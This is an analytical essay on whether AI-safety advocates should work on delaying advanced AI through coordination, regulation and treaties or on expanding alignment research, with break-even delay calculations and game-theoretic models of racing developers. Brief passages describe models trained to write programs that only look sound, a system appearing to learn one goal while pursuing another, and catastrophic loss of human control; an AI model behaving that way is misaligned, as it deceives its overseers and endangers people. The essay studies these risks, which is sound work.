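# Buying time for AI safety through coordination, compared with expanding alignment research

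## What are the two strategies, and why compare them?

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many people in the field fear that companies will build systems far more capable than today's before anyone knows how to align them, and some think the result could be human extinction. People who share that fear have two broad strategies. One is field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people so that more alignment research happens before the dangerous systems arrive. The other is buying time, which means trying to delay those systems so that safety work can advance further before they arrive. Most ways of buying time depend on coordination, in which several companies or states hold back because the others do, by agreement, law or shared norm.

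The explicit comparison goes back to November 2022, when Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued on the forum LessWrong that about half of all alignment researchers should be buying time instead. The idea has since reached a wider public. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay by Thomas Larsen and five others from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. They want the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

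### Why alignment takes people and time

Current alignment methods rely on people to rate or correct what a model produces, and training pushes the model towards what they approve of. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that humans can no longer supervise models reliably once the models surpass them. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow a long program cannot tell whether it is sound or only looks sound, so her approval can train the model to write programs that only look sound. The essay is still optimistic. It treats the problem as one that researchers can solve by experiment as models improve, and attributes the slow progress to a lack of serious effort in a field that it estimated had about 300 full-time technical researchers.

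Adding researchers helps because people can do much of the work in parallel, and because a larger field is more likely to include the rare person with the right idea. But some of the research is serial, with each step depending on the result of the one before, so adding people cannot shorten it. Other work requires experiments on kinds of models that don't exist yet, so it has to wait until someone trains them.

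In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith argues that at each stage of AI development, developers need enough time to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but is giving his own views, expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research eventually, because human researchers are too scarce and slow. The time those systems had would still matter, because the amount of research done before the danger arrives is, very roughly, the number of researchers multiplied by the time they have. A person can try to increase either one.

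### What counts as buying time

The simplest case is a company that delays its own work. Carlsmith describes two versions. In "burning a lead", a company that is ahead of its rivals pauses to work on safety and resumes by the time they catch up, so the delay can last only as long as its lead. In "dropping out of the race", a company slows down knowing that others will pass it, though it can still produce safety research for everyone to use. The remaining companies are then as dangerous as before, apart from any benefit they get from that research.

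Companies can also make commitments to one another. *Ways to buy time*, the follow-up to the 2022 post, cites a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with, and start helping, another project close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It also cites Anthropic's commitment not to publish findings that would push AI capabilities past the state of the art, which Anthropic hoped would set an example for other laboratories.

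Governments can impose delay by law. "How to pace the US frontier", published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, makes tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this route, at least compared with international agreement, because a state already has the legal means to make companies jointly take steps that none would take alone. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards.

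The usual argument for a treaty is that a national law applies only within that country's borders. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues that if superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere, the agreement has to cover the whole world. The speaker contrasts this with a plan in which American companies race to stay ahead of China, which might leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

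Another approach is persuasion, in which Larsen and his co-authors placed most of their hopes in 2022. They thought the date of AGI depended largely on how worried the leaders and researchers at AI laboratories were, and on whether they had something concrete to do about it. They expected laboratories whose staff were worried and had practical options to train fewer large models, publish less and be readier to make agreements with competitors. So they recommended conversations with laboratory staff, conferences, and demonstrations of models misbehaving.

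Much of this persuasion was itself research. One of their examples is a paper by Lauro Langosco, who showed that a system trained by trial and error can appear to learn one goal while really learning another. They counted such work as buying time because it might convince laboratories that alignment is hard. A commenter on the post replied that under so broad a definition, close to half the field was already buying time, whereas the authors had estimated a fifth. The same experiment can count as either strategy, depending on whether the researcher hopes to persuade a developer to wait or to learn how to fix the fault, so any estimate of how many people are pursuing each is imprecise.

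### Pausing and slowing, alone and together

A pause stops some category of AI development for a period. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower speed. Writers use the terms interchangeably: Semafor described the 2026 plan as a "temporary pause", while Axios reports that its creators call it a "verified slowdown". The second name fits better, because AI would keep advancing under the plan. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the scenario as one in which only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown.

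Carlsmith prefers standing rules that apply afresh at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet the standard and move on. He thinks it is misleading to picture one big pause in which researchers make a large amount of progress while development is stopped, and then the race resumes as before. A pause gives safety work a fixed number of months, whether or not it needs them, while standing rules give it as many months as it turns out to take, as long as the rules hold and nobody outside them catches up.

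It matters just as much who takes part. *How to think about slowing AI*, a contribution to a 2023 debate about pausing, rates several cases:

| Who slows, and when | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One careful leading laboratory, at once | Bad | It delays AI slightly, then loses its influence as others pass it |
| All leading laboratories, at once | Bad | They use up their lead early and cannot slow down later |
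| All leading laboratories, just before dangerous systems | Great | The delay falls when it is most useful |
| The United States, by a moratorium at once | Bad | A short one brings faster progress afterwards; under a long one, laboratories elsewhere take over |
| The United States, by strong regulation | Good | Laboratories must act safely, though only where the law reaches |
| The whole world, by a strong treaty | Great | No laboratory may act unsafely, unless the treaty collapses |

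These verdicts assume that the leading laboratories of 2023 were more careful than whoever would replace them, and they leave out politics. A reader objected that a leading laboratory that shut itself down over safety would send a costly signal, and that governments and researchers might respond in ways that calculations about leads don't capture. The objection is speculative, as its writer admitted, but it means that "bad" in the first row holds only if everyone else carries on as before.

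### The 2022 proposal

A few months earlier, Larsen and colleagues had been urging almost every technical person they met to work on the core of the alignment problem. Now they estimated that about 80 percent of alignment researchers were doing so and 20 percent were buying time, and they wanted the share buying time to rise to between 40 and 60 percent. They also wanted the share of competent community-builders (people who recruit for the field) working on buying time to rise from about 10 percent to about 30 percent.

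Their first reason was that someone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every researcher in the field another year to work, while someone who does research adds only their own output.

The next was end time, meaning time gained just before someone would build dangerous systems rather than years earlier. By then the field would be at its largest and would understand the problem best. Researchers would know what kind of system they had to align, and might have AI assistants that made a year's work, the authors guessed, five to ten times as valuable as a year's work in 2022. Not every delay adds end time. If laboratories publish less today and AGI comes a year later as a result, the field still gets more people, more knowledge and more serial research, but not an extra year with the assistants or with near-final systems.

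They also argued from comparative advantage. They thought alignment research is extremely heavy-tailed, with a few people producing most of the value, and that the best researchers might be worth more than 50 to 100 times the median one. A median researcher who buys time therefore buys it for people far more productive than she is. They also thought that buying time requires more common skills than alignment research does. They judged that a typical participant in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could write a paper that made the danger concrete but would probably not found a new line of research.

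The last argument for buying time was its side benefits. A company worried enough to slow down may also accept a higher alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of building a system safely. It may also withhold a dangerous model or move some of its staff to alignment work.

Most of this argument concerns what a year of delay would be worth, and much less of it concerns whether an alignment researcher who changes jobs can gain any noticeable part of a year. The authors listed "buying time is not tractable" among the objections and replied that they doubted it, because there seemed to be many things nobody had tried. That is weak support, since a method may be untried because people could see it would fail. A footnote gives a rough estimate that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research, but the authors were already revising it.

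Their argument also depends on their background assumptions. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, which from late 2022 means between late 2027 and late 2037. They also thought alignment was hard and unlikely to be achieved by default or by the approaches then in use. Someone who expects alignment to be easy will see little value in an extra year, and someone who expects AGI in forty years will see ample time to train new researchers. In 2022 they also said they had thought little about measures involving governments. Larsen's 2026 proposals consist largely of such measures, so he has the same aim but now favours quite different means.

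### Different standards of ambition

The following month, Katja Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She sketched the conversation as she had heard it over the years. Some people propose building a godlike, perfectly good AI to prevent a bad one. When told that this is ambitious, they reply that it is important and that they are very clever. Fifteen years later, they give up. Someone then suggests stopping the dangerous AI from being built, and they reply that coordinating so many people is too unrealistic even for them.

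Grace argued that people responded inconsistently to obstacles. They met enormous obstacles in technical alignment with enormous effort, but stopped discussing how to slow AI down when they saw obstacles of perhaps similar size. She suspected a habit of treating every force as either zero or unlimited, which led people to dismiss a delay because it could not last forever, or a regulation because it would miss some projects. She argued that even a one-year delay would give geopolitics and public opinion a chance to shift, and might lead to more years of delay.

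She said she was describing one person's view of a large community, and that she could "go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise. Her argument shows that people dismissed the option too fast, but not that coordination is as achievable as technical progress. Anyone who asks for evidence that a campaign will delay AI should also ask for evidence that new researchers will solve alignment problems.

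### The next person or dollar

The most natural reply to Grace is that the alignment community is so small that doubling it is relatively easy, whereas buying time means getting many actors to stop doing something they have strong incentives to do. The commenter who questioned the 2022 headcount made this point briefly. A field of a few hundred people doubles when a few hundred more find jobs in it, and no competitor has to agree. Companies in a large and profitable industry resist slowing down even by a few percent, because each would forgo income and risk losing its place.

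This intuition compares unlike things, though it is plausible. Doubling the number of researchers may produce much less than double the progress, while even a small delay affects everyone in the field at once. A person choosing between the two strategies needs to know their tractability, meaning how much of a goal one more unit of effort or money achieves. An important goal can still have low tractability. For example, a sound global treaty might be worth more than any research result, but working toward it for a year would be a poor use of a particular person's time if their work didn't change the chance of a treaty.

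The choice is about where the next person or dollar should go. No one can assign the whole effort, and neither strategy is much use without the other, because alignment research needs both researchers and time. As more people work on one strategy, the case for sending the next person to the other gets stronger. Larsen and colleagues made their claim "on the margin" and wanted researchers with promising ideas to stay where they were, though critics immediately objected to moving so many of the others. Carlsmith supports significant effort towards restraint but rejects the view that the safety community should almost entirely abandon technical work for it.

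Two people who agree on all of this can still choose different strategies because they have different opportunities. An engineer at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, may have some say over when a model is released. A graduate student has no such say but may have an idea for an alignment experiment.

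## How much delay is worth one more researcher?

Multiplying the number of alignment researchers by the time they have gives a rough measure of their output. A fuller version includes how fast they work:

output = N × w × t

Total research output is N × w × t, where N is the number of researchers, w is what an average researcher produces in a year, and t is the number of years left. Raising any of these by 1 percent raises output by 1 percent, so one more researcher adds as much output as a certain number of days of delay.

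### The break-even delay

Suppose an average researcher would spend all the remaining t years on alignment. She would produce w × t. If she works on buying time instead and delays dangerous AI by d years, the rest of the field has d more years and produces about N × w × d more. The two amounts are equal when

d = t ÷ N

This is her break-even delay, the delay she must expect to cause to match what she would have added as a researcher. With 300 researchers and ten years left, it is 12 days. With 600 researchers and five years left, it is 3 days. The first scenario fits how many people saw the field in 2022. The second is nearer the present, since a 2025 estimate put technical safety work at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The delay is a quarter as long in the second scenario because twice as many people would use each extra day and she would give up half as many years of her own research.

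The same reasoning applies to a single year of work. In a field of N researchers, a year one person spends buying time is worth as much as a year of research if it causes a delay of 1/N of a year. For a field of 300, that is 1.2 days, however many years are left.

Forum user Emrik worked this out in a November 2022 comment on Akash (2022), *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the buying-time proposal. Emrik wrote that the sentence about a year's delay giving the whole field another year had changed their mind more, and faster, than any other sentence they could remember. According to a later note on the same comment, Emrik had become much less optimistic about buying time but still considered it a high priority to look into.

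The 12 days are an expected value. A one-in-thirty chance of delaying AI by a year counts the same as a certain delay of 12 days, and any chance of bringing AI forward is subtracted. Max Clarke, another commenter, thought that estimates for buying time should extend well below zero, because a clumsy attempt could fail and also make AI researchers less willing to cooperate later. Someone with a one-in-twenty chance of delaying AI by a year and a one-in-sixty chance of hastening it by a year would produce an expected delay of about 12 days, which is the break-even point.

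Alignment work can also speed up AI development. The commenter RobertM pointed out that many advances in capabilities (what AI systems can do) came from projects that began as alignment work. In a field of 300 researchers with ten years left, a researcher whose findings bring dangerous AI 12 days closer cancels out her whole contribution.

Larsen and colleagues estimate in a footnote that each hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research. Converted into days in the same way, for a field of 300, this means a year of such work delays AI by about 2 to 6 days, compared with the 1.2 days needed to break even. The hours are "quality-adjusted", so the delay could be smaller if the hours gained are better than today's. They called several assumptions conservative but did not publish the calculation, so nobody can check the key step, from a year of someone's effort to 2 days of delay.

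### People who are not average

The formula is for an average researcher, who would have to cause a delay of 12 days to break even. Someone ten times as productive would need four months, and someone a tenth as productive would need little more than one day. If a few people produce most of the value, as Larsen and colleagues believed, then most researchers are below average and would break even with a delay of less than 12 days.

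Some people also contribute through other researchers' work. Emrik gave the example of an idea that is hard to learn but makes everyone who learns it a little more efficient. If it made the whole field 1 percent more productive for the remaining ten years, it would add as much as a 36-day delay, or as three more average researchers in a field of 300. Field-building can add more. A recruiter who brings in ten average researchers who would otherwise have done something else adds as much as a 120-day delay. Comparing a good time-buyer with an ordinary researcher therefore understates what field-building can do, since the person choosing between the two may be able to recruit.

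The single-person figure is also misleading for large groups, because the people who leave don't use the extra time to do research. If the share of alignment researchers doing direct research fell from 80 percent to 50, in line with the 2022 proposal, and everyone were equally productive, those who remained would need 1.6 times as long to do the same work. With ten years left, the people who moved would together have to cause a six-year delay. Multiplying the break-even delay for one person by the number of people moving would give less than four years. Six years is far longer than 12 days, though the loss would be smaller if the most productive researchers stayed.

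### Does the size of the AI industry matter?

Linch, another commenter on the 2022 proposal, estimated that there were roughly 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. Slowing capabilities work by 1 percent would therefore mean offsetting the work of 300 people, while growing alignment research by 1 percent would take 3 recruits. Linch concluded that a person would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research for the switch to make sense, but admitted to being confused, because another intuition strongly supported the proposal.

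Suppose one capabilities researcher quits and nobody replaces him. If progress depends only on headcount, AI slows by one part in 30,000, or about three hours over ten years. One more alignment researcher is worth 12 days of delay, about 100 times as much, so an activist would have to persuade a hundred capabilities researchers to quit to match what she could do by working on alignment herself. If the researcher who quits takes an alignment job, he adds research worth 12 days of delay to the three hours, so nearly all the benefit comes from his new job.

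Emrik replied that the comparison was confused because the number of people pushing capabilities reduces the chance of success for both research and buying time, so it cancels out. The formula for the break-even delay includes only the size of the alignment field and the time left. If the capabilities workforce grew until only five years remained instead of ten, an alignment researcher would also have only five years to contribute, and her break-even delay would fall from 12 days to 6.

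Linch answered that buying time conflicts with the interests of AI developers in a way that research does not. If alignment became as easy as installing a free software package, Linch expected all the major laboratories to adopt it. Linch also argued that asking people to hold off on building AGI gets harder as more of them have a stake in it, including people outside research whose livelihoods depend on AI. Emrik accepted this, but added that a good argument can reach more people in a larger industry, and that governance measures have more effect when they cover more people.

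Emrik is right that a day of delay is worth the same to 300 alignment researchers whether 3,000 or 30,000 people would otherwise have used it to advance capabilities. Linch is right that the size of the industry affects how hard it is to cause a delay. But Linch's factor of 100 applies to persuading people one at a time, and many current proposals work differently. A law that binds a few companies slows everyone who works for them, and the effort it takes depends on how hard those companies fight it. That could be more or less than 100 times the effort of recruiting, and neither Linch nor Emrik offered a way to estimate it.

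### Diminishing returns

So far each new researcher has added as much as the one before. That is unlikely to hold in practice. As a field grows, people take the easier problems first, spend more time coordinating and sometimes duplicate one another's work. A common way to allow for this is to raise the number of researchers to a power:

output = N^λ × t

The returns exponent, λ, determines how much output grows as the field grows. Doubling the field doubles output when λ = 1, as before, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 (the square root of 2) when λ = 0.5. In the second case, increasing the time left by 41 percent would have the same effect as doubling the field. If five years are left, that is about two more years.

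For small changes, 1 percent more time raises output by 1 percent, and 1 percent more researchers raise it by λ percent. Buying time is therefore the better choice if 1 percent more time costs less than 1/λ times what 1 percent more researchers cost. The break-even delay for one more researcher falls from t ÷ N to λ × t ÷ N.

| λ | Extra time that equals doubling the field, with 5 years left | Most to pay for 1% more time, relative to 1% more researchers | Break-even delay for one of 600 researchers |
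|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | The same | 3 days |
| 0.5 | 2.1 years | Twice as much | 1.5 days |
| 0.25 | 0.9 years | Four times as much | 0.8 days |

The right value of λ depends on the kind of work. One forum commenter contrasted invention with engineering. If progress needs an idea, and each researcher has the same independent chance of finding it in any given month, doubling the number of researchers halves the average time to find it, so λ is 1. The commenter thought that doubling the staff saves much less time in engineering. If each step has to wait for the one before, λ is close to 0 and adding people barely helps. Alignment research includes all three kinds of work, so a single λ is an average that can change with the mix.

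Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a similar assumption for computing power. In this economic model of a frontier AI company, half of what the company learns about safety comes from work that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for safety research. If the company increases that share from 5 percent of its computing power to all of it, a twentyfold increase, it learns only 2.74 times as fast. For small changes near the starting point, the assumption is equivalent to a λ of 0.25. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They also describe computing power, so they may not apply to researchers.

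With diminishing returns at λ = 0.5, the people moving out of research in the 2022 reallocation would have to delay AI by about two and a half years, not six, to make up for their absence. Linch's factor of 100 stays the same if diminishing returns apply equally to capabilities research. One resignation among 30,000 people then delays AI by about an hour and a half instead of three hours, but the delay that matches one researcher in a field of 300 also halves, from 12 days to 6. An activist would still need about a hundred resignations to match one researcher.

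### A growing field

A delay adds time at the end of the period, when the field will probably be larger than it was at the beginning. Suppose the field starts with 100 researchers and grows by 25 percent a year. Over five years it does about 821 researcher-years of work, rising from 100 in the first year to 244 in the fifth. A sixth year adds another 305, or 37 percent. In a field of constant size, it would add 20 percent.

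A growth rate of 25 percent is in line with recent experience. For example, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that non-technical safety work, such as policy and advocacy, has about 500 full-time equivalents and is growing by roughly 30 percent a year.

Growth lowers the break-even delay further. If a field of 600 researchers grows by 25 percent a year, it will have more than 1,800 in the sixth year, and one extra day of work by all of them will equal five years of work by one person. With λ at 0.5, the break-even delay is about 17 hours, and a sixth year adds 28 percent to the work of the first five. One percent more time is then worth nearly three times as much as 1 percent more researchers, up from twice as much without growth.

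All this works only if the growth continues. The 2022 proposal would have moved some of the people who recruit researchers to buying time. If that cut the field's growth from 25 percent a year to 20 percent, the field would do about 9 percent less work in five years and would need nearly four more months to make up the loss. A one-month delay would be too short to make up for that, but a one-year delay would provide about three times the extra time needed.

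### Ten times the money or ten times the time

In a later forum discussion comparing time with funding, one participant guessed that the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on AI capabilities. They agreed that more time would do more good than more funding, but argued that multiplying safety funding by ten was relatively attainable, while multiplying the time left by ten was nearly impossible. Raising the budget now would also make a larger one easier to get later, since governments tend to base each budget on the previous one.

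The claim about funding has some support. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit that mostly funds AI safety projects, puts safety spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year and AI spending in the hundreds of billions. The speaker expected shares in Anthropic and OpenAI worth billions of dollars to become available for safety soon. A tenfold increase in funding is therefore plausible, while multiplying a remaining five years by ten would mean waiting until the 2070s.

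But a tenfold increase in funding would not achieve as much as a tenfold increase in time. The participant's own guess was that four times the funding is worth about twice the time (λ = 0.5). On that guess, ten times the funding is worth only about 3.2 times the time, so matching it would take an extension from five years to about sixteen rather than fifty.

A delay on that scale is very ambitious, but people do propose it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Counting from 2026, that extends the remaining time from four years to fourteen, a factor of 3.5. At λ = 0.5, the field would have to grow to about twelve times its size to have the same effect. The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast, so it isn't evidence that governments will agree to it. It does suggest that a delay need not multiply the remaining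 years by ten to be worth pursuing.

Even with this correction, the cost of a tenfold increase can mislead a funder with some money to give. A tenfold increase is equivalent to about 230 successive increases of 1 percent, and the funder is choosing among the first few, which may cost far less than the last. Multiplying the time left by ten may be impossible, but adding 1 percent could still be cheap if, for example, companies would accept a few weeks of extra testing. Equally, a field may be easy to grow tenfold over a decade, while an extra million dollars this year does little because there is nobody good to hire. The decision rule therefore needs the price of adding the next 1 percent to the time left and to the field.

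If the world spends $100 million a year on safety research and five years are left, 1 percent more funding for the whole period costs $5 million, and 1 percent more time is 18 days. If λ is 0.5 and applies to money as it does to people, an 18-day delay is worth about as much as 2 percent more funding, or $10 million. A funder should then prefer to buy time if she expects to be able to cause that delay for less. If current spending is $300 million a year, the limit is $30 million. Nobody in the discussion estimated what an 18-day delay would cost.

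The same participant did suggest a way to compare the political difficulty. Someone else had replied that a serious halt to AI progress could easily cost $3 trillion in lost economic value, which made buying time look far more expensive than funding safety work. The first participant thought it was easier to persuade a government to give up future income than to spend money, and guessed that getting it to spend $1 is about as hard as getting it to give up $10 to $100 of future value. On that guess, a $3 trillion sacrifice is as hard to obtain as $30 billion to $300 billion of safety funding, which is still hundreds of times the existing budget. Other people would also bear the $3 trillion loss even if the campaigners did not, so the political ease of winning a delay does not settle whether it is worth it to society.

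The formula also leaves out the cost of paying researchers during the extra years. A funder with a fixed sum to spend before dangerous AI arrives would have to spread it over a longer period. If λ is 1, she gains nothing from the delay, since half as many people working for twice as long do the same amount of work. If λ is below 1, she gains something, because a smaller field produces more per person.

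### What the research itself is worth

The break-even delay does not depend on w, the rate at which researchers work, because w affects both options equally. If alignment research achieves nothing, neither more time nor more researchers would help. It can therefore be clear which strategy is better even when the benefit of either is unknown.

Gan shows how much depends on this rate. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control) during that period at 75 percent if a company goes at full speed. Gan then supposes that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance to 40 percent, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later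 danger to achieve this.

If research is half as productive, the same equation gives a 57 percent chance of catastrophe after the pause. If research is useless, the chance is about 76 percent, slightly higher than with no pause, because existing systems stay in use and still carry some risk during the pause. The drop from 75 to 40 percent is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that a year's pause would reduce the risk that much. Gan says nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

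The other inputs are uncertain to different degrees. N can be counted, though people may disagree about who belongs in the field. The time left is a forecast, and the 2022 range of 5 to 15 years gives a break-even delay of 6 to 18 days for a field of 300. Moving λ from 1 to 0.25 changes the break-even delay by a factor of four. Estimates of the resources needed to cause a delay could be wrong by much more than that. If extending the time left by 1% takes 100 times the resources needed to grow the field by 1%, as Linch first supposed, λ would have to be below 0.01 before buying time made sense in a field of constant size. If one law could slow every leading company at once and a few dozen people could get it passed, buying time would be the better choice at any λ in the table.

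## Why is it hard to get competing AI developers to slow down?

How hard it is to delay AI development depends mainly on the companies and governments that would have to accept the delay. Suppose five equal companies could each pause for a month. Each pause costs the company that makes it 10 units of profit and improves safety by an amount worth 4 units to each of the five. A company that pauses alone loses 10 units and gains 4. If all five pause, each loses 10 and gains 20, for a net gain of 10. But a company that continues while the other four pause gains 16 and loses nothing, so it does better by 6 units. This is a collective action problem, because each company bears the full cost of its own pause but shares the benefit with everyone else.

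In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its standard name, the prisoner's dilemma, though the name may make coordination look harder than it is.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

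The five companies above face a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would have preferred to cooperate.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should stay at his post if he expects his partner to stay, and go after a hare if he expects his partner to leave. Either hunting together or hunting separately is stable once both hunters expect it.

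Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt, because a catastrophe would kill the winner too. In his example, two countries can each rush or hold back. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the global order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 percent, and the order falls somewhere between the two.

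Carlsmith does not put values on these orders, but we can illustrate the example by assuming that your own order is worth 1 to you, the rival's 0.5, a shared one 0.75 and extinction 0. We also assume that if both sides rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | average of 0.5 and 0.2 = 0.35 |

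If the rival holds back, you get 0.675 by holding back and 0.5 by rushing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable even if nobody enforces it. If the rival rushes, you get 0.35 by rushing and only 0.2 by holding back, so mutual rushing is stable too. With these values, holding back has the higher expected payoff if you think your rival is more than about 46 percent likely to do the same.

An agreement between two such players can work without punishments if it gives each side enough confidence in the other, for example through inspections. But as Carlsmith points out, a government that treats its rival's defection as certain, and prepares to defect itself, can bring about the race it predicted.

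If the danger were greater and everyone recognised it, neither country would even need to trust the other to hold back. Suppose that both countries rushing raised the risk of extinction to 80 percent. If one country rushed, the other would then get 0.15 from rushing too and 0.2 from holding back, so each should hold back whatever it expects the other to do. Grace compares this kind of coordination to the way the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody would gain by eating it.

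### Players who see less danger

These results depend on what each player believes. Suppose a leader thinks the AI his own side builds has only a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.95 to him, while also holding back leads to a shared order worth at most 0.75, the value if mutual restraint removes the danger completely. If the rival rushes, he gets 0.575 by rushing and 0.2 by holding back. He therefore rushes in both cases.

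He might still sign a binding treaty. If he thinks the rival's AI is as dangerous as in Carlsmith's example and gives himself an even chance of winning, mutual rushing is worth 0.575 to him and mutual restraint 0.675. But if he thinks his chance of winning is above 63 percent, he prefers the race to a treaty that both sides would keep perfectly. Carlsmith warns that a player like this fits neither game, because he rushes whatever others do and may not want a general slowdown.

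Even a player more worried than this may rush. If a shared order is worth 0.75, anyone who puts their own side's risk below 25 percent would rather win than share a perfectly safe outcome. Many people who take the danger seriously give estimates in that range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

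Someone who puts their own risk from rushing at 20 percent may still choose restraint if they care less about who wins. Rushing against a restrained rival is worth 0.8 to them. If they value a shared order at 0.95 instead of 0.75, mutual restraint with a 10 percent risk is worth 0.855, so they hold back. Advocates of a slowdown can therefore make progress by persuading people that the danger is large or by making the shared outcome more attractive to each side.

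In Carlsmith's example, each country may think its own project carries a 50 percent risk and its rival's 60 percent, but they cannot both be right. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the same pattern among companies. Each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

### Why the number of parties matters

A deal is harder to keep when it has more parties. If each party keeps its word with probability 0.9, and each decides independently, the chance that all 5 parties to a deal keep their word is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With 20 parties, the chance is 0.12. For the 20-party deal to be as reliable as the 5-party one, each party would have to keep its word with probability 0.974.

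The stag hunt makes this worse, because a party that expects someone else to cheat has a reason to cheat first. Each party in a group of 5 sees a 66 percent chance that all the others will hold back, compared with 14 percent in a group of 20. In the two-player game, restraint needed a 46 percent chance that the rival would hold back. If a single defector has the same effect as the rushing rival in that game, the group of 5 can sustain restraint but the group of 20 cannot.

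In practice, the parties do not decide independently. A good inspection system makes all of them more likely to comply, and one open breach can end the agreement.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Developers can also choose how much to cut back on safety, rather than just whether to rush or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

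A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second number, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the rival's AI would have been equally safe. But the team also has a 1/n chance of having won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

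s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but its lead over the second team limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is that lead divided by the level of enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is half as strong, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4. The table compares the average risk over all possible leads with the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, with μ = 1.

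| Enmity and information | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| e = 1, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| e = 0.5, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

In both of these cases, adding teams always increases the danger unless every team is already completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to merge, along with building trust between them to reduce enmity. They found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

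In the model, public information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does. The model includes no agreements, so it cannot show whether monitoring would help by confirming that a rival is keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry.

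### Money, and the few companies competing for it

The sums at stake give each company a strong reason to keep going. In July 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on those stocks. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares that November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A slowdown that hurt share prices would affect pension savers and politicians as well as the companies' owners. Directors might also have to defend it in court. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists directors' duties to shareholders and private lawsuits among the legal risks.

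A company that delays a model alone can lose customers to its competitors. A joint slowdown would cost each company less, because customers would have no better model to switch to and much of the revenue would arrive later instead of disappearing. Investors would still lose money from the wait.

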